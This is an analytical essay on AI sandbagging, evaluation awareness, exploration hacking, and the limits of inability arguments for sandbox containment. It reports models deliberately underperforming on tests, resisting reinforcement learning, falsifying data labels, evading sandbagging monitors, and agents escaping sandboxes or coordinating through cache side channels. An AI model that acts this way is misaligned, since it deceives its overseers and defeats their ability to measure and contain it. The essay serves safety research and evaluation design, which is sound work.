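Larger token budgets and better harnesses help a model that fails by accident, but they are unlikely to help one that fails deliberately.

Suppose four agents fail to escape the same container, so all four score zero. The first refuses, saying it won't attack a computer system. The second tries three commands and gives up with most of its budget left, which is a lack of effort. The third would have found the way out if its harness hadn't deleted its earlier reasoning, which is under-elicitation. The fourth notices the way out, doesn't use it and reports that it found nothing. Only the fourth sandbagged, because it concealed an ability it had.

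A model may sandbag with good intentions, for example by deliberately giving wrong answers about dangerous viruses so that nobody gets the right ones. This is close to a refusal, but to the tester it looks like a lack of knowledge.

### What a model needs in order to sandbag

To sandbag, a model has to recognize the test, have a reason to fail it, and fail plausibly. Most capability tests are easy to recognize from the prompt. SandboxEscapeBench, for example, tells the model that it has a challenge to complete.

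A model might underperform on purpose because a high score would lead the developer to retrain it, restrict it or decide not to release it. But the developer can also cause underperformance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests. In those cases the model may underperform because of its training, without reasoning about it.

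Deliberate failure is hard to make plausible. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options per question scores about 25%, but one that avoids the right answers scores lower, and it must know them to do so. On 100 questions, a guessing model would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), neuropsychologists have used this principle for decades to identify people who feign an impairment.

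Checking for below-chance scores has not transferred well to small language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. That check alone would have missed the sandbagging, although the lopsided choice of positions was a clue.

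Programming tasks seem harder to fail convincingly, since it takes some skill to write a program that runs but contains a believable mistake. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models underperformed more when prompts strengthened their impression that they were in a test. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code.

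### Three ideas from 2024

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that a prompt could make leading models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. This established that models could sandbag when told to, but not that they would otherwise. Newer models are better at sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, can evade even monitors that look specifically for sandbagging.

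Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models, which researchers train to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to measure what the model can do, then test whether an elicitation method recovers that ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples worked well, and reinforcement learning mostly worked too. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later built more robust locks, and fine-tuning still recovered the ability.

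Tice and colleagues (2024) proposed noise injection, which means making small random changes to a model's weights. An ordinary model usually gets worse as the noise increases. A sandbagging model may temporarily get better, because the noise can disrupt whatever is holding it back before it damages the underlying skill.

These experiments mostly tested whether a method could recover an ability that the researchers knew the model had. In a real evaluation, testers don't know whether the model is sandbagging, and a method that mistakenly flags models as sandbagging is of little use to them.

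### An auditing game with five models

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, set up a contest. One team of three or four people built five models, some of which hid ability, and a second team of the same size tried to identify which ones did. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, noughts and crosses, and hacking exercises in a sandbox. For comparison, the second team also had a small model it knew to be honest.

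Two of the models were password-locked. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. The other three were harmless and could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from. The builders could add distracting habits to any model, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that they assigned to each model.

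| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the investigators were right only about Oak. They recommended deploying only Cedar, which was one of the two sandbaggers. Training let them catch Cedar and clear Maple, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak and finished with two right out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

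The investigators probably exaggerated their probabilities, since winning required giving at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model. Five models are also too few to estimate how often such an audit would fail. In an easier practice game, where the builders made little effort to mislead, the investigators caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The result therefore depends heavily on how hard someone worked to hide the underperformance.

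### Why the investigators accused the wrong models

In the first phase, the investigators relied mainly on reading transcripts and changing the prompt. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, where the errors looked like those of a weaker model, but they found many reasons to suspect the harmless models. An automated reader suggested that Baobab might have aimed for its 49.9% on the science questions because a middling score attracts no attention. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made it look larger, so the investigators expected more from it, and the ordinary failures of a small model looked deliberate.

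The team based most of its verdicts in that phase on changing the prompt, which was no more reliable. They tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in performance. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was a poor guide to what was normal.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. These were trained on examples of honest and dishonest statements, and they gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tests. But Baobab's habit of using double negatives also set off the probes, and the probe for Oak didn't work. The investigators couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception or something else, so they gave little weight to Cedar's scores, even though these were their best evidence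 against it.

Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where a model sandbagged and 1.04 where it did not. The difference is statistically significant but too small to show whether a model sandbagged on a particular test. The ratio also tends to exceed 1 for an honest model, because it uses the best of several noisy scores. For models that had only been prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2, so noise injection appears to detect prompted sandbagging much better than trained sandbagging.

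### What one correct example recovered

The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on a single transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem from the same test. This recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. Cedar always scored higher after this training than it did when given its password, and it improved most on the tests where it had hidden the most ability. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises, but the researchers discovered this only after the game because the investigators ran out of time to train models on tasks that used tools.

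Oak's password unlocked only 13 points, so the training also brought out, or taught, ability that the unlocked model hadn't shown. That helps testers find the most a model can do, but it makes the training a poor test of whether the model was sandbagging. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on the science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, where their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves in the example.

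Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers train models on examples of each dangerous task before trusting a low score, even if they don't suspect sandbagging. This training also corrects low scores that occur because testers failed to draw out a model's full ability.

For Oak, which hid only one skill, the example had to come from the right task. Training it on other tests made almost no difference, whereas training Cedar on one test raised its scores on most of the others. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any hidden performance, although earlier studies had found that it could.

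This is a problem for tests of sandbox escape, because testers can write a correct example for a container with a known weakness, but nobody has one for a sandbox that has never failed. An example from an easier container might work on a model like Cedar but not on one like Oak.

The positive result also comes from artificial cases. Both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, started as the same Llama model, and underperformance that is trained into a model may be easier to remove than underperformance that a model reasons its way into. But a model that has to reason about how to fail may reveal its plan in writing, while Cedar and Oak could fail without such reasoning.

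### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Without a correct example, testers can use reinforcement learning, which only requires them to recognize a success. But the model supplies the attempts, which gives it some control over what it learns. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model changes what it tries in order to influence the result of its training.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied this with GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. For an attempt with reward *r*, the method calculates

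*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and makes the attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the training has nothing to strengthen. The score stays flat, exactly as it would for a model that lacked the skill.

Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to underperform when a cue suggested a safety test. On a programming benchmark, one model passed about 65% of test cases without the cue and about 20% with it. Its faulty programs ran without errors, so models that are trained to underperform don't have the trouble making believable mistakes that prompted models do. Reinforcement learning restored the ability of a less strongly trained version, but not of the most strongly trained one. On biology questions, another model got worse during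 training whenever the cue was present, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

Reinforcement learning had mostly recovered the hidden abilities of Greenblatt's password-locked models, so a model's failure to improve under such training once looked like decent evidence that it lacked the ability being tested. Jang and colleagues show that this evidence can be misleading. However, they tested only one family of models and one version of the training method, and a stronger procedure might have succeeded.

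Their tests of defences were more encouraging. Fine-tuning on correct examples restored the biology score in 10 steps and the programming score in about 100. Monitors reliably distinguished the sandbagging models from weaker honest ones, even from the final answers alone. Noise injection worked better than in the auditing game. It temporarily raised programming accuracy when the cue was present and steadily lowered it when the cue was absent. The researchers expected much of this because the models openly discussed their plans to underperform.

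They also found that models have more trouble resisting training when a task gives partial credit, because attempts that fail in different ways earn different rewards. Testers who train a model to escape from containers could therefore reward intermediate steps as well as capturing a flag.

### Models that nobody trained to sandbag

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for covert misbehaviour in ordinary models. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 found documents indicating that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test. In its reasoning, o3 planned to get enough answers wrong to stay under the limit. This shows that an ordinary model can decide on its own to sandbag when it finds a reason. It does not show how often such reasons arise, because the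 scenario supplied an obvious motive.

Across the study's scenarios, o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Training on written principles against covert action reduced the rate to 0.4%. The researchers could not attribute the whole improvement to better values, because the models often recognized that they were being tested, and experiments indicated that this recognition itself made covert action less common.

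Jang and colleagues put models in a simulated training run where high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining, and varied how much the models knew about their situation. When told little beyond the fact that they were in training, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to protect dangerous information. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and suggested how to underperform, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

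In another version, 12 models had to find the same information in files. A judge model classified 23.3% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained everything and 17.9% when they contained the least information. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously, and that many of them reason about their training without acting on it. That seems fair for models that find nothing about their training, but 17.9% is substantial for models that had only read some files, which agents routinely do.

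OpenAI's system card for Astra adds results from two outside testers. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. In Apollo's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like sandbagging, this gives the researcher a spoiled result instead of a refusal, though the model falsifies someone else's data rather than failing its own test. Sol's rate shows how common covert interference can be when a model cares about the outcome, even though nobody had trained Sol to deceive.

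### Recognizing a test

A sandbagging model needs evaluation awareness, among other things, but this awareness affects well-meaning models too. In one OpenAI training run, the share of cases in which the model voiced awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo found higher rates in newer models. At the same reasoning setting, Astra voiced suspicion in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%, and Astra's rate reached 50.6% at its maximum setting. The newer Claude models in Siren had voiced suspicion about as often or more often.

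Apollo had only three days with Astra, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are weak evidence of whether the model is aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model recognized the tests so often.

These figures count only the suspicion that a model expresses. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognize a test without saying so or acting on it, and researchers can sometimes detect this unspoken recognition with probes. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than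 measured.

Different measures can also show changes in opposite directions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Anthropic reported more voiced awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, while data from Petri, an automated testing tool, showed less. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

### What an agent can learn about its testers

A sandbox can reveal a lot about the people who built it. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in one of its own sandboxes and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed. The sandbox's only outside network access was through internal services that connected the agent to language models.

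The agent identified AISI by name from traces in the network configuration and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also retrieved a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used their names to reconstruct an accurate history of some of AISI's research. After each round, AISI removed the clues it knew about, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. The agent concluded from this information that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation.

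AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment measures what an agent can discover rather than what it would normally look for. Even so, an agent that searches a container for a way out will see many of the same settings. Removing every clue may not help, since AISI warns that an unusually empty environment also suggests a test.

### Attempts to suppress the awareness

The simplest approach is to tell the model that it is not in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker when it classifies a situation as an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. This result comes from one specially built model, and a suspicious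 model might not believe the denial.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity, using a technique called steering. They find a pattern that distinguishes test-like situations from ordinary ones, then weaken or strengthen it while the model works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025) in which steering made a model behave more as it would in deployment. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that similar interventions changed how models responded to harmful requests. These experiments show that awareness of being tested causes some of the behaviour. In the marker experiment, however, steering worked less well than the plain sentence in the prompt.

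OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to distinguish from real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, replayed each one up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol complete it with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, so the simulation was not fully convincing. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's lower count therefore isn't explained by the awareness it voiced, although it might be explained by awareness it didn't voice.

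### Why the two kinds of test fail differently

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share *s* of the tests, the measured rate is 2% × (1 − *s*). If it recognizes half of them, testers measure 1%. If it recognizes 95%, they measure 0.1%, while the rate in real use is still 2%. Results on a propensity test can therefore improve steadily even if the model has only become better at recognizing tests.

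Testers can't correct for this by dividing by 1 − *s*, because they don't know *s*, which includes suspicion the model doesn't voice. Awareness also doesn't always improve behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 did some of its worst hacking while it believed nothing around it was real.

Occasional sandbagging distorts capability tests less because a single success shows that the model has the capability. A model that sandbagged on each attempt with 90% probability, and otherwise succeeded, would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing 50 attempts in a row. But a model that recognizes the test from its prompt will see the same prompt on every attempt. If it underperforms every time, more attempts won't expose the sandbagging, and the testers will wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability.

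To counter sandbagging in a capability test, testers can train the model to escape from a container, because they want to know the most it can do. Training doesn't help in a propensity test because it would change the inclination they are trying to measure. Instead, testers have to make the test more convincing or observe the model in real use.

### How often do today's models sandbag?

The common view is that current models rarely sandbag on capability tests unless trained or prompted to. This view rests partly on experiments like those of Jang and colleagues, in which most models that knew little about their training did not try to resist it, and partly on the belief that testers would notice sandbagging. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues wrote that models at the time probably couldn't hide sandbagging reliably without special training, but they offered no strong assurance of this.

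That belief depends on models reasoning in writing, as o3 did about its chemistry test. The evidence for it has weakened over the past year. When OpenAI instructs models to follow odd rules in their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complies in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning is of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor that sees only a model's actions would struggle to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability.

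OpenAI argues that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when instructed to, and that it cannot yet hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. A task that requires such reasoning would still leave evidence. This is more reassuring about complicated sabotage than about sandbagging, because a model may need very little reasoning to deliberately ignore a way out of a container.

The evidence therefore still best supports the view that sandbagging is rare, but less strongly for Astra than for the models of 2025. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" that models' reasoning is becoming less informative to monitors. He sees no good substitute for it at present.

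## The inability argument: from failed escapes to the claim that a system cannot break out

When an agent fails to escape a sandbox, its developer usually wants to claim that it won't escape in use because it can't. That claim goes beyond what the failed attempts show. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers mostly relied on this inability argument, often without stating it. They tried to write the argument out in full for hacking.

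They wrote it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

### From hacking in general to one sandbox

The template starts with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk and breaks it down into claims that evidence can support. Some steps split a claim into parts, such as one for each type of attacker. Others replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. For example, "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability-finding tasks", which is a valid replacement only if the tasks resemble finding vulnerabilities in real systems. The template also lists defeaters, which are specific ways the argument could fail.

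Goemans and colleagues had human attackers in mind, with the model as their tool. For a confined agent, the attacker is the agent itself and the target is its own sandbox. The developer wants to show that the agent can't leave this sandbox while doing its work, and the evidence is that it failed every attempt in a test. Getting from the evidence to the claim takes five premises:

1. The test tasks cover the routes that matter.
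2. The testers drew out as much ability as the deployed agent could achieve.
3. The model did not sandbag.
4. The sandbox in the test matches the one in use.
5. Nothing important changes afterwards.

Goemans and colleagues define inability as being incapable "even absent any safeguards", and use the word "control" for cases where safeguards hold the system back. By that definition, a claim that a system cannot break out of a particular sandbox is partly a control claim, because the sandbox is itself a safeguard. The claim can become false if the model is replaced by a stronger one or if an administrator is careless with the sandbox.

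The template treats every claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the five premises. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If a premise is false, the agent's failed attempts no longer show that it can't escape, though it may still be unable to.

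### What a row of failures proves

Even with all five premises in place, the agent may have failed by chance. If it succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After five failures, the bound is 45%. (The Wilson interval, another common method, gives 43%.) After 300 failures, it is about 1%, but an agent with a 1% success rate still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

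Together, the two steps imply that if the true escape rate is at the upper bound, the chance of at least one escape in *N* later attempts is 1 − 0.05^(*N*/*n*).

| Test attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one escape in 100 later attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | More than 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
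| 5,840 | 0.051% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case, not a forecast, because the true rate may be zero. If there are as many later attempts as test attempts, the worst case is 95%, however large the test. Reducing it to 5% takes about 58 test attempts for every later attempt.

A developer can afford enough tests to cover 100 later escape attempts. The 5,840 test attempts required would cost about $58,000, at the roughly $10 that AISI gives as the average cost of a long hacking run. Covering a million later attempts would cost nearly $600 million. Covering a million ordinary runs would take far fewer tests, because most of them contain no escape attempt. But a developer who counts on this is no longer relying on inability alone, because it also needs evidence about how often the agent tries to escape.

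### Why 300 runs may count as one

The formula assumes that every attempt is an independent trial with the same chance of success. Repeated attempts on one sandbox differ in what the model tries, but they all run against the same software. If one software update in 100 opens an easy hole, a tester who makes 300 attempts on a single version has sampled only one update, and for *n* = 1 the upper bound is 95%.

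A shared flaw also makes escapes less frequent but larger. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, one gets out on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If instead there is a 1% chance that a bad update lets all 100 out together, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none escape.

Communication between agents makes an escape more likely, and a test of isolated agents would miss this added risk. Suppose that an escape takes two discoveries, and that an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each. An isolated agent makes both only once in 10,000 attempts, so among 100 isolated agents the chance of an escape is about 1%. If the agents can exchange notes, one can supply the first discovery and another the second. The chance that at least one of the 100 makes a given discovery is about 63%, so the chance of an escape rises to 63% × 63%,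 or about 40%.

OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, but in July they shared a way out through the package service. After that service was removed, agents that OpenAI later used to attack its own safeguards found a way to communicate through side effects of the processor's cache, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI has since added checks for attempted collaboration.

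The same problem affects layers of protection. If two barriers each stop 99% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 should pass both. But if both depend on the same login service, a single flaw there may open both. To address this weakness, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the standard that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet.

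### Routes that no test contains

A test covers only the weaknesses that somebody thought of, which by definition excludes zero-days. Experts also misjudge flaws they know about. In 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first considered them unexploitable because of the product's other protections. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. Testing each flaw separately could have missed this attack.

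Goemans and colleagues argue that a test doesn't need to cover every escape route, only the easiest ones, because a model that fails those is unlikely to manage anything harder. This is a good argument for weak models. A model that can't exploit a documented misconfiguration, for example, probably won't discover a new flaw in a hypervisor. But the argument no longer works for the strongest models, since results on SandboxEscapeBench's hardest tasks went from no successes to full coverage within months. Once a model passes the easy tasks, the argument has to rest on the tasks it still fails, and it is much harder to show that these cover every route that matters.

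The template makes no inability claim about attacks unlike any seen before. Instead, the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur too quickly for these measures to prevent it. A zero-day escape falls between their two categories, because the method may be familiar while the flaw is new. The template therefore gives only limited support to the claim that a model good at finding flaws will not find one in its own sandbox.

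Evaluators can also be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on, particularly when a release depends on the result. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

### Matching the agent's own effort

In the template, how much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. For novices, a test can use limited effort. For sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues ask for a search as thorough as the one METR's guidelines describe, plus a safety margin in case an attacker has better private data.

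Testers of a confined agent have to match what the model might do on its own initiative, since there is no outside attacker to match. The model may be more persistent when pursuing its assigned goal than it ever was when prompted to escape. OpenAI's research model, for example, had been trained to persist and collaborate.

On the other hand, the developer decides which tools a confined agent gets, how long it runs and what it remembers, and it has no such control over a criminal using the same model. It can test the agent with ten times the budget it plans to allow, then enforce the smaller budget. If the agent can't exceed that budget, this is a strong reply, and it makes the second premise easier to defend for confinement than for misuse.

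Sandbagging is central to a safety case about confinement, because the model under test is also the one the sandbox has to hold. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging hypothetical, thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it, and considered it less relevant to a safety case strictly about misuse. Their main protection against it is fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, but for a sandbox that has never failed, nobody has a working escape to train on.

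Their second defence relies on the trend across a family of models. They reason that a scheming model could resist fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in ability, and that smooth improvement from one model to the next is evidence against such a jump. A trend in test scores is weak support, because sandbagging would lower the scores. They also mention pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. Pretraining loss is probably harder to fake, because researchers calculate it from the model's predictions on ordinary text, without asking it to perform a suspicious task.

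OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a closely related measure, to compare models across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If a model's perplexity improved sharply while its score on escape tasks stayed flat, evaluators would have good reason to look harder for hidden ability, but this would not show whether the model could get out of a particular sandbox.

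### The sandbox in the test and the sandbox in use

The fourth premise failed in two of the 2026 incidents, even though it sounds like the easiest to secure. Anthropic mistakenly believed its test machines were offline, and OpenAI had validated its sandbox but left a connected service beside it. Customers can also change a sandbox's settings after the developer has tested it.

Software can check part of the match before each run. For example, it could try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. This check would have caught Anthropic's open connection but missed OpenAI's indirect route through the package service. A test therefore has to cover the whole system the agent can reach. Under OpenAI's newer guidelines, attackers should probe every service a model could touch during training, according to The Indian Express'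 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

The fifth premise is false for almost any system in use, since models, tools and the list of known flaws all change. Engineers in other industries accept this and keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains. An AI developer can do the same by listing the events that invalidate a test result, such as a new model version or a new flaw in the hypervisor, and repeating the test after each one.

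This only helps if the developer acts on a bad result, and Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model. OpenAI has sometimes acted despite such incentives. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived more than GPT-6 Astra and more readily went ahead without the user's permission. But OpenAI also cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which suggests that the incentive is real. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it at all, so its safety case has to anticipate much more at the start.

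### Attacking the boundary itself

A developer can attack the exact sandbox it plans to use, fix the flaws it finds and repeat the process, instead of inferring from a benchmark that a model is too weak to escape.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used attacking agents to test its training systems. It had cut many of the connections around these systems but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, each giving limited internet access. Engadget reports that agents also escaped from the virtual machines separating them from their hosts. OpenAI patched the flaws and informed the vendors. SandboxEscapeBench had left open whether models could get past a hypervisor, and these results are a strong reason not to rely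 on a hypervisor alone.

Such attacks can uncover zero-days in the real system, which a benchmark made of published flaws can't. If the attackers find nothing in a round, that result is evidence only about attackers of that strength with that budget.

Comparing the findings of separate teams gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. If two teams each find ten flaws and five are the same, each has found half of the other's flaws. If they searched independently, there are probably about 20 flaws in total, five of them still unknown. Two teams running copies of one model would tend to share blind spots, so their results would overlap more and the estimate of remaining flaws would be too low.

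Sandbagging can also undermine this method. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If a model deliberately left a flaw out of its report, the flaw would remain and the developer would believe the search had covered it. The developer could secretly plant some flaws to see whether the model reports them, though the model might recognize them as a test.

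Removing a connection gives better protection than repairing it. A zero-day in a logging service can't give an agent internet access if the service has no connection to the internet. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without live internet access, and it built an offline collection of web pages so that agents could still practise browsing. According to Engadget, OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. But many of the jobs customers give agents require internet access, so this protection can't extend to every product.

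### Evidence that the model would not try

A different kind of safety case, which Goemans and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, is based on the claim that the model won't escape even if it can. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know which flaws exist, because a model that reliably stops at a boundary would not go through a hole in it, whether the hole came from a zero-day or a bad setting.

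The evidence for such a disposition comes mostly from propensity tests, and the zero-success formula applies to these too. If a model behaves well in 300 scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour in similar scenarios could still be about 1%. The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. A good disposition also doesn't help much when the model is mistaken about where the boundary lies, as when Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated.

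Multiplying how often an agent tries to escape by how often attempts succeed in tests can understate the risk. If an agent tries to escape in 1% of its runs and 1% of test attempts succeed, the estimated risk per run is one in 10,000. But an agent doing ordinary work may try because it has noticed an opening, and then its attempts will succeed much more often than those of an agent that a tester told to break out of a sound sandbox.

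OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and wider system controls as the model moves towards release and gains access to more things. This order is reasonable, but it means that the case for a widely used agent depends heavily on evidence about its inclinations, which is hard to obtain without the model recognizing the test.

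Because an agent might exploit a zero-day vulnerability, neither attacks on the boundary nor propensity tests can establish that it cannot escape. Attacks on the boundary can support a claim that escape has become harder or that a particular route no longer exists, and propensity tests can support a claim that the agent seldom tries to escape in situations like those tested. A developer who needs more assurance has to limit what an escaped agent could reach and make sure an escape would be detected quickly.

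### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show compliance by other means, and that the European Commission's enforcement was to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

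Appendix 3.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with the second and third premises. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the evaluation, including sandbagging. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects the model to operate. These methods include fine-tuning, better tools and more computing power during the test.

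This would stop a developer from relying on a score like GPT-5.2's in SandboxEscapeBench without investigating why the model gave up. But "minimize" is weaker than "eliminate", and "state of the art" is a low standard when the best available method is poor. A developer could do everything researchers know how to do about sandbagging and still have weak evidence that a model didn't sandbag.

The Code's reach also depends on when a model counts as covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles its duties under EU and Californian law, applies to externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise from getting around oversight. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model during an evaluation, a stage that rules based on release can easily fail to cover.

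### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting the argument earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

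The guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, address several of the weaknesses in the inability argument:

- Developers should attack their sandboxes and infrastructure with partly trained versions of the model in training, after a safety analysis. This keeps the attacker close in strength to the model that the sandbox has to hold.
- They should track how often the model recognizes a test, and set levels at which training has to stop.
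- They should store transcripts so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them later.
- Live monitoring should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

Under the guidelines, automatic graders also should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its plans. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a company's internal use of a model or the model's release to customers.

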